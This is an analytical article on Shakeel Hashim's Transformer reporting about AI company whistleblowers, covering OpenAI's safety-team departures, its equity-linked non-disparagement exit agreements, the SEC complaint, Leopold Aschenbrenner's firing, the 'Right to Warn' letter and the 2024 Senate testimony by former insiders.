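# Shakeel Hashim's reporting on AI whistleblowers and employee speech at AI companies

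## Who Shakeel Hashim is and how Transformer covers AI company insiders

Shakeel Hashim is a London-based journalist who edits Transformer, an online publication about the politics of artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has reported on people who leave AI companies or speak out against them, including researchers who resign over safety and former staff who sign open letters or testify to lawmakers. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, do much of their most important work in private, so outsiders may learn of a skipped safety test or a broken promise only if an employee tells them. Employees thinking of speaking up have to consider their contracts, their jobs and the law.

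Hashim was previously a journalist and editor at The Economist, the technology site Protocol and the financial news company Finimize, according to Transformer's staff page. He also ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a possible danger to humanity. Hashim is now on the leadership team of Transformer's parent, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also pays the salaries of early-career reporters at other newsrooms.

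### From weekly digest to newsroom

Transformer began as a private weekly email in which Hashim summarized AI news for several hundred people in government, universities and non-profits. After about a year, in 2024, he opened it to everyone. His launch note promised occasional articles as well as the digest. One of the first four articles was about safety staff leaving OpenAI, so he covered AI company insiders from the start.

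Hashim did most of the work himself for more than a year, though Transformer's late-2024 archive also has several articles by Lynette Bye. In September 2025 he relaunched Transformer with Jasper Jackson as managing editor, Celia Ford as a San Francisco Bay Area reporter, and a section for outside opinion run by Jamie Condliffe. Veronica Irwin joined as a Washington policy reporter in February 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*). According to a Transformer job advert that April, the newsroom had four people and the publication had over 11,000 subscribers.

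Transformer publishes original reports, opinion and short summaries of other outlets' news, often in the same email. The issue headed *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, from the week of the relaunch, is typical. Hashim opens it with a signed analysis of a US Senate bill on waivers from federal AI rules, arguing that the waivers would last too long. The issue also includes original reporting. The staff write that they asked every other frontier AI company (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models) whether it would join Anthropic in backing a California safety bill, and that none did. Most of the rest is one-line summaries marked "reportedly" or attributed to another outlet, whose reporting is the evidence for them. Under "Moves", the issue lists the departure of OpenAI safety researcher Stephen McAleer without giving a reason.

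Transformer's longer investigations rely on its own sources. *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites a text message in which the head of an advocacy group told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders of his project. The article also includes a denial from Leading the Future, the political fund behind the group, that it ever received OpenAI money.

### Funding and sympathies

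In the note launching his newsletter, Hashim called it "unashamedly opinionated" and wrote that AI needs regulation. He also disclosed that he had advised many AI safety organisations on communications, and that the Tarbell programme supporting him got some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He wrote that the funder had no editorial control, but that "the potential for bias is there".

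That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become Transformer's main funder. Tarbell has other donors, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute's grant page, *Tarbell* (2025), records $150,000 for a programme that pays established journalists to report on AI harms, rather than for Transformer itself. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* puts the institute's support at between $100,000 and $1 million, as reported by Tarbell. Hashim disclosed the connection in the analysis of the Senate bill, where he quoted a Future of Life Institute employee, called the man's claim perhaps overstated but "directionally correct", and added in brackets that the institute funds his publisher.

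Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders do not choose or review stories, and reporters disclose the relationship when they write about a funder. The publication takes no advertising, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. Reporters must put criticism to its target before publication. Conflict-of-interest disclosures cover romantic and financial relationships but explicitly exclude friendships. AI safety is a small field and Hashim used to advise organisations in it, so friendship may well be a more likely source of bias than romantic or financial ties.

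Another tie is through Cullen O'Keefe, one of the seven former OpenAI employees Hashim named in a 2024 list of departures. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists O'Keefe as a donor to Tarbell in 2025. The recorded gift came after the list, so it is unlikely to have influenced the list.

OpenAI has objected to Tarbell's funding. It complained to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written the network's story about OpenAI's legal threats against critical non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's director responded that OpenAI was attacking the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". Tani credited the fellows with real scoops but advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an outside body with a point of view. That concern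 applies at least as strongly to Transformer, which Tarbell publishes.

These ties probably matter more for which stories Transformer picks and how it frames them than for facts that other people can check. It is usually possible to check who has left a company, but much harder to check why.

### Contracts and ways of speaking out

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a former employee to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024, at a cost he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. He could therefore say publicly that he had lost trust in the company's leadership. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*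 explained that a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still kept him from describing everything he had seen.

People also confuse whistleblowing, leaking and resigning in public. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, fits the first half of that definition because in October 2024 he accused the company of breaking copyright law, an allegation that appears in Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). He made the accusation in public and not to a regulator, which may matter a good deal for legal protection.

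Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, whatever the motive. OpenAI gave leaking as its reason for firing the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. A leak that exposes a danger can also be whistleblowing, but many leaks are about harmless matters such as product launches.

In a public resignation, an employee leaves and announces why. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did this in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who left within about a week, some of them just as publicly. Such a letter need not reveal a secret or accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

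Journalists often use "whistleblower" for all of these people. When thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called them whistleblowers in its headline but complained that they offered few details.

### The list of departures from OpenAI

On 17 May 2024 Hashim published "OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned that week. They jointly led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Hashim counted six other safety-focused employees who had left, according to a summary by the aggregator Best of AI (2024). He also reported that OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team, and he compared the departures with an earlier wave in 2021.

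The same week, Hashim posted seven names on X, and this was the list that spread. A commenter copied it into *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, as a list of people who had "quit / been purged". In *OpenAI: Exodus*, the blogger TheZvi replaced O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and law, with the researcher Ryan Lowe. Lowe may also explain why the article had eight people and the post seven. The Decoder, working from reporting by Vox, listed the same seven people as Hashim.

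The table gives Hashim's names, with the details mostly from TheZvi and, for Saunders's position, from Fast Company Middle East.

| Name | Work at OpenAI | How the person left | Public explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led Superalignment | Resigned, May 2024 | Confident that OpenAI would build safe AI; leaving for a personal project |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Resigned, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
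| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | OpenAI fired him, April 2024 | Alleged leak (the company's reason) |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | OpenAI fired him, April 2024 | Alleged leak (the company's reason) |
| William Saunders | Manager in Superalignment | Resigned, February 2024 | "No comment" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Safety researcher | Resigned, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
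| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy and legal | Left for a research institute | New job |

Only two of the seven had publicly blamed the company's approach to safety. Sutskever's reasons for leaving are less clear than they appear in the table. He was one of the board members who tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, so he might have found it difficult to stay whatever he thought about safety.

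Whether seven departures is a lot depends on how many people there were to begin with. TheZvi cited an interview in which Leike had put Superalignment at about 20 people six months earlier. Five of Hashim's seven worked on that team, so it had lost roughly a quarter of its members and both of its leaders. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo later estimated that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) and that about 16 remained. Kokotajlo had quit in protest, and his count depends on who qualifies as AGI safety staff. Neither figure comes with a normal turnover rate for comparison, and AI researchers change jobs often.

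### Richard Ngo's resignation

On 14 November 2024, six months after the first article, Hashim reported another departure in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. Richard Ngo had worked at OpenAI since 2021, most recently on AI governance, and had been a safety researcher at Google DeepMind before that. The article quoted his message to colleagues, in which he wrote that much about the past year at OpenAI remained unexplained to him, and that he now found it harder to believe his work there would do good in the long run. He also wrote that he had come to see how hard it was to contribute to the "go well" part of OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well.

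Near the end, Hashim's article notes that Ngo's concerns were not his only reason for leaving OpenAI and that he had "really enjoyed" his time there. The headline and the line beneath it mention only the concerns, so someone who read no further would get a simpler story than the one Ngo told. Data Center Dynamics ran a similar headline, *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*, but the first words its article quotes from Ngo are "There was no single main driver of my decision".

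By then Hashim's list had grown to thirteen safety-minded people, counting Ngo. New names included Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, and Miles Brundage, who had been Ngo's boss. Rafieyan reported in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* that Brundage had left to have more independence and freedom to publish. Hashim lists Aschenbrenner and Izmailov among those who "have all also left", which is accurate but groups two people whom OpenAI fired with people who chose to leave.

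John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is hard to classify in any such count. Hashim placed him among departures "not primarily focused on AI safety", but Schulman had taken over Leike's role in May, and in August he moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Adding him to the list would weaken the usual interpretation of it, because he wrote that he was not leaving over a "lack of support for alignment research". Capital Brief's *OpenAI co-founder defects to Anthropic, president takes extended leave* quoted a post in which he said OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to that research.

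### Reading a list of departures

The safest inferences from these lists are about capacity, because they don't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI lost both leaders of Superalignment and then closed the team. It broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. These changes left fewer people with long experience of these problems in the groups set up to work on them.

Departing employees' motives are harder to establish, largely because of their contracts. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. Suppose that 90% of worried leavers would keep quiet under such terms, and 95% of contented ones would have nothing to say anyway. An outsider could then infer almost nothing from silence about which sort of person had left. So Saunders's "no comment" shouldn't count as evidence of contentment, and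 it is only weak evidence of alarm. Warm farewells should also carry less weight. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one commenter doubted that resignation messages were very informative, since people have incentives to be nice about each other. Another replied that Sutskever could have been just as nice without mentioning safety. Criticism is better evidence, particularly from someone like Kokotajlo who expected to lose equity over it, though it remains one person's judgement of the company.

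Lists compiled from public announcements also miss people who leave quietly and everyone who stays. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in the summer of 2026 without any announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Most of OpenAI's staff had backed Altman during the attempt to remove him, which The Decoder took as a sign that distrust of him was not widespread. But employees with equity had money at stake in the company's survival, which weakens that inference.

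Repeated turnover in the same kind of job is somewhat better evidence than a running total, since it depends less on who counts as a safety person. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* traced a series of departing safety leaders back through Brundage to Leike. This pattern suggests that OpenAI has trouble keeping the job filled. The company may overrule its safety leaders, or rivals may keep hiring them away, but someone would have to describe what happened inside the company for us to know which.

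## How OpenAI's exit agreements kept former employees silent

Many of the people who could have explained the departures from OpenAI had promised, on leaving, never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Kelsey Piper of Vox uncovered this in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), which came out on 17 May, the same day as Hashim's first article on the departures. Her second article, five days later, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Hashim's account of the agreements relies on her reporting.

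### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that for many was worth more than their salary. New employees signed paperwork that required them, if they left, to sign a "general release" within sixty days or lose their units. That term usually means a promise not to sue over past disputes, so even a careful reader could have thought the requirement harmless.

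The threat covered vested equity, which an employee has already earned under the terms of the grant. Companies routinely take back equity that hasn't vested. Threatening to take vested equity is "egregious and unusual", Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper.

When employees left, OpenAI gave them a much longer document to sign as the general release. In it, they promised never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement's terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause making anyone who broke these promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". According to the post, OpenAI had used lifelong non-disparagement terms since at least 2017 and began linking them to equity in 2019.

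Departing employees often had little time to get legal advice. A good lawyer might have argued that the joining paperwork required only a simple promise not to sue. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the joining paperwork allowed sixty. One person asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

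Piper also found that after one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and instead warned him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. These are organised sales where holders of a private company's equity can sell it for cash. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so he might have had no other way to sell. The company could have left him with units worth millions on paper and still truthfully said that it had never taken anyone's equity.

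The incorporation documents of the holding company for OpenAI's equity let OpenAI alone decide who could join a tender offer. They also let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo risked equity worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If he was right, losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000 at most.

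He was paying for the right to criticise OpenAI later, and he wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say. The right was also fairly narrow, since his original confidentiality agreement still applied.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, saying it would not cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". He could not have counted on this when he refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and write that the law offered him "scant protection".

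### Why a threat can work without being used

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Piper reported no case in which it had, so this may well be true. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* argued that the company could have silenced people with the threat alone.

We would expect to see no cancellations whether the threat was empty or worked perfectly, because a threat that everyone obeys never has to be carried out. Suppose a former employee with a $2 million stake thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it over a critical blog post. The post then has an expected cost of $100,000 and brings the employee little or nothing in return. Even a small chance of losing their OpenAI units might be enough to silence someone who has most of their wealth in them.

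The secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to tell who was under such a threat. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released by around the end of May 2024.

It is less clear how many people the threat to equity silenced. In the discussion under the post, a former employee who had signed and had since joined the AI testing organisation METR wrote that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. It hadn't occurred to them that OpenAI could take the equity back. They thought confidentiality agreements and the informal ways a company can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues did more to discourage criticism. This person had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before, so they had less to lose than most. The threat probably mattered more to people who still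 held equity, but removing it would leave the other pressures in place.

### Did OpenAI's executives feign ignorance?

Hashim covered the agreements in the 24 May 2024 issue of Transformer, in a summary of Piper's findings with his own judgement added. He called the practice "very bad" but thought it was "perhaps worse" that OpenAI's executives "seem to have feigned ignorance about it". His argument can be set out as follows:

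1. On 10 April 2023 Sam Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity.
2. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, signed a letter telling leavers that they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive agreement itself.
3. On 18 May 2024 Altman apologised for the provision and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have".
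4. People who sign a document know what is in it.

The first three premises are well supported, because Vox published the key documents and Altman apologised publicly. The fourth, which Hashim leaves unstated, is weaker. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, and Altman may not have read this one closely. He also apologised for a provision in the exit documents, but his signature was on the incorporation documents. He could have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel equity without knowing that staff were using that power to pressure people who left.

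The signatures show that Altman either knew about the power or approved terms governing his employees' pay without learning what they were, so they don't prove that he lied. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not directly answer. That makes it somewhat less likely that he didn't know, though companies avoid such questions for many reasons.

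The case against Kwon is stronger because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me". He partly admitted fault, but it is hard to see why the team would have needed to discover a threat stated in a letter he had signed. Piper quotes no denial from Lightcap or Yoon. The evidence against the people Hashim calls "execs" therefore varies considerably.

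Kwon's timeline also casts doubt on OpenAI's first response to Piper. On 17 May a spokesperson told her that the company would not cancel the equity of people who refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." If Kwon was right, people at OpenAI had known for weeks that the company had threatened cancellation in its paperwork. The spokesperson may not have known, but the answer was still misleading. This is arguably better evidence of a lack of candour than Altman's signature, because it doesn't depend on what anyone remembered from a document signed a year before.

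On 22 May, Altman and other executives took staff questions about the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Todor Markov, a researcher who later moved to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Fortune (2025) reported the declaration, which accompanied a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge declined to accept the brief. According to Futurism, Markov reached his conclusion because Altman denied at a staff meeting that he had known of the clause, and Vox then published the signed documents. Markov witnessed what Altman told staff, but he seems to be making the same inference as Hashim about what Altman knew.

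Hashim's hedge, "seem to have", is about right for Altman. His ranking of the two wrongs is more debatable. The agreements may have restrained hundreds of people over several years, which is a lot of harm compared with a few misleading statements. But OpenAI's remedy was largely promises by the same executives, so former employees had good reason to care whether those executives were honest.

### The two gaps in OpenAI's remedy

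OpenAI announced on 22 and 23 May that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones. Hashim wrote that the company would release them from "NDAs", which was imprecise because they still had to protect confidential information. He also identified two gaps.

One limit on OpenAI's release of former employees from their nondisparagement obligations was an exception for agreements in which "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are probably more likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may also know the most. Bloomberg therefore reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, not all.

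Kwon later went further in a letter to five senators on 31 July. He stated that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024). Their summary does not mention mutual agreements. If "all" included employees with such agreements, Kwon's letter closed this gap.

The release had practical problems too. One former employee wrote under the LessWrong post that OpenAI had released them from the non-disparagement obligation but not from the obligation to keep the agreement secret, so they had to ask permission to say they had been released. The employee at METR pointed out that the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which made the legal status of an email from OpenAI unclear.

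Hashim also questioned whether people who had refused to sign could take part in tender offers. OpenAI had told Piper that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not answer her question about excluding people who refused to sign. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported a month later that OpenAI would no longer exclude former employees who worked for competitors, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told Piper.

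The same CNBC report described broader changes. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million. OpenAI now promised everyone the same limit. It also promised not to enforce provisions that let it buy back people's equity against their will at "fair market value". Current employees would still get priority if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

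Former employees were then able to sell shares. In December 2024, SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from about 400 current and former employees, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. Former employees were guaranteed the chance to sell at least $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported plans for another sale of about $6 billion that would also include former employees.

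OpenAI opened its tender offers to former employees as a group, and CNBC reported no exception for critics or people who had refused to sign, which mostly settles Hashim's question. But a former employee with a large stake could still have to wait longer than a current one to sell all of it.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and then sent its chair a letter on 1 July 2024 urging it to act. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported this on 13 July. The whistleblowers wanted an investigation and a fine for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*.

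Their argument rested on an SEC rule against impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The rule covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement as well as actual enforcement, so OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled any equity would not be a complete answer. Warren and Trahan list four terms that the whistleblowers considered illegal:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
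- a requirement to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities
- secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward and compensate whistleblowers

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long opposed restrictive NDAs, obtained the letter from whistleblowers and shared it with reporters. He said in a statement that OpenAI's agreements "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

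On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The answer to the last question would have shown whether the consent requirement had ever stopped anyone. He set a deadline of 15 August, but it is not clear what OpenAI told him.

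OpenAI's fullest known answer is Kwon's letter of 31 July to the other senators. In it, he voided the non-disparagement terms and wrote that the employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked in reply which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. An employee whose signed contract still requires the company's consent would get little reassurance from the handbook.

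Hashim wrote little about this in Transformer. His 19 July issue mentions the complaint in one sentence in the policy section, but does not mention the four terms or Grassley. The 5 and 12 July issues do not discuss the exit agreements. On 26 July he reported that five senators had asked OpenAI about its safety commitments, but he did not mention the agreements.

It is unclear whether the SEC investigated the agreements. No fine or settlement over them seems to have become public by late 2026, but the SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so this is weak evidence that the agreements were lawful.

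## Insiders who spoke out: a firing, an open letter and Senate testimony

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

The exit agreements put pressure on people who were leaving OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner accused the company of punishing him for a warning he gave while he still worked there. Hashim reported this in June 2024, in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Aschenbrenner gave the following account:

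1. He wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful.
2. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.
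3. The board pressed OpenAI's leaders about security. They told him they were very unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.
4. He later shared a document about safety and security measures with some outside researchers. He said that this was normal at OpenAI and that the document contained nothing sensitive.
5. A lawyer asked him about his views on AI progress and government involvement, what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman, and whether he and the Superalignment team were "loyal to the company".
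6. OpenAI fired him, several months after the warning. He said the company told him that the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

Aschenbrenner shared two documents with different audiences, which makes it hard to tell whether his firing was retaliation. Sending the memo to directors was whistleblowing, since a board can make a company fix its security. He later sent another document to outside researchers, which may have been a leak, and OpenAI said it fired him for leaking.

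If Aschenbrenner quoted OpenAI accurately, someone who shared the same document but had never written to the board would have received a warning. His dismissal would then be retaliation, even if the document did contain something confidential. An employer can fairly punish a second offence more harshly, but his first offence seems to have been telling directors about a security risk.

He said OpenAI objected specifically to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already published its goal of solving alignment within four years. That goal set a deadline for safety research without saying when OpenAI expected AGI, but an outsider could have guessed the rough date from it, so this would have been a minor leak.

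The questions about loyalty suggest another possible motive. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who did not sign the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, and OpenAI's leaders may have fired him for that. This would be a troubling reason to fire a safety researcher, but it would not be retaliation for the memo.

All of this comes from one interview with Aschenbrenner on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and he had the most reason to present the firing as unjust. OpenAI did not respond to Hashim's request for comment. That week Aschenbrenner also published a long series of essays arguing that AGI could arrive by 2027, and announced an investment firm built around AGI. Being seen as someone who had spotted dangers early probably helped the firm. Hashim mentioned the firm in Transformer's 7 June issue, but not in the article about the firing.

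Hashim attributed the claims to Aschenbrenner, but commented that this account made OpenAI seem to be looking for an excuse to fire him. That is a fair reading of one side of the story. The written warning would be much better evidence than his account. If it cited the memo to the board, it would confirm his most important claim.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, the day the interview came out, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text. Seven people signed by name:

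- Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI
- Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind
- Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind

The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

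The signatories argued that AI carries serious risks, from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The companies had acknowledged these risks themselves. The signatories also argued that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that unusual forms of corporate governance cannot fix this. OpenAI was an obvious example, because its non-profit board had tried to remove Altman and he was back within days.

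They then argued that outsiders knew too little to hold the companies to account. The companies knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. That left current and former employees among the few people who could raise the alarm. But confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns outside the company, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

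The signatories therefore asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
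- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The premises are fairly strong, but they don't easily support the remedy. If companies avoid oversight for financial reasons, they might also break a voluntary promise to tolerate critics for the same reasons. The signatories could answer that a company can waive its own contracts immediately, while a new law may take years.

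The promise about confidential information is probably the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to be free to go public until then. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate. In Aschenbrenner's case, the promises would have covered his memo to the board but probably not the document he sent to outside researchers. If that document was confidential, he would have had to try other routes first.

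OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". It also created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously, according to Platformer. The hotline only partly meets the signatories' request for anonymity that staff could verify and a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

### GPT-4 in India

Platformer complained that the charges were vague and that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in The New York Times' article about the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why their charges seemed so vague.

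That explanation is reasonable, since the signatories were complaining about confidentiality. But it fits people with little to reveal just as well as people who knew a great deal. We would learn more by checking their specific claims when they make them.

Hashim wrote in the 7 June issue that OpenAI had let Microsoft use GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this to The New York Times, then admitted after publication that Kokotajlo was telling the truth. The admission is good evidence, because a company has little reason to confirm an embarrassing allegation that is false. It shows that Microsoft skipped a safety process, but not that anyone was harmed.

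Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters have little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for this omission, because signatories can propose a testing standard without revealing secrets.

Hashim's brief item on the letter came below his items on antitrust and Aschenbrenner. He wrote that the group had "called for better whistleblower protections" but did not list its four demands. The most useful part was probably Microsoft's confirmation, particularly for anyone who had read only the original denial.

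### Testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, four insiders testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee: Saunders, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, former Google employee Margaret Mitchell and former Meta employee David Evan Harris.

When people asked Saunders in May why he had left OpenAI, he answered "no comment". He later told senators that he resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. In the meantime, OpenAI had released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, which may have made it easier for him to speak.

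Saunders's most specific allegation, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This supports what Aschenbrenner wrote in his memo, though the two men had worked on the same team and may have learned of the problems from each other. It is not evidence of why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner.

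Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the methods for finding dangerous capabilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He said the company's newest model could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and he feared that OpenAI would miss something worse in a later model. He asked for outside testing before and after release, and for a clear point of contact and legal protection for whistleblowers.

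Toner had written in her testimony that serving on OpenAI's board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Asked for an example, she described the launch in India (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users without approval from its joint deployment safety board with OpenAI. Hashim had written that OpenAI "let" Microsoft do this, while Toner called it a breach by Microsoft. The difference affects how much blame OpenAI deserves, and Microsoft's admission, as Hashim reported it, does not show which account is right.

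She also said that people inside OpenAI had worried about whether it was keeping its safety commitments before it launched GPT-4o, a day ahead of a Google event. She had left the board by then, so her account was second-hand.

Senator Josh Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's own testimony about OpenAI's extensive safety testing and asked whether it was accurate. She replied that the company's activities could be described that way, but that the question was how much testing is enough and who decides. This answer is more moderate than a critic might have given, which makes her other claims somewhat more credible. She told Hawley that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed.

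Hawley's questions drew on Toner's earlier account of why the board fired Altman, which Hashim had covered in Transformer's 31 May issue. On the TED AI Show podcast, Toner accused Altman of "outright lying to the board". For example, she said he had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. If she was right about the safety processes, directors had good reason to want memos like Aschenbrenner's, because they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them about problems.

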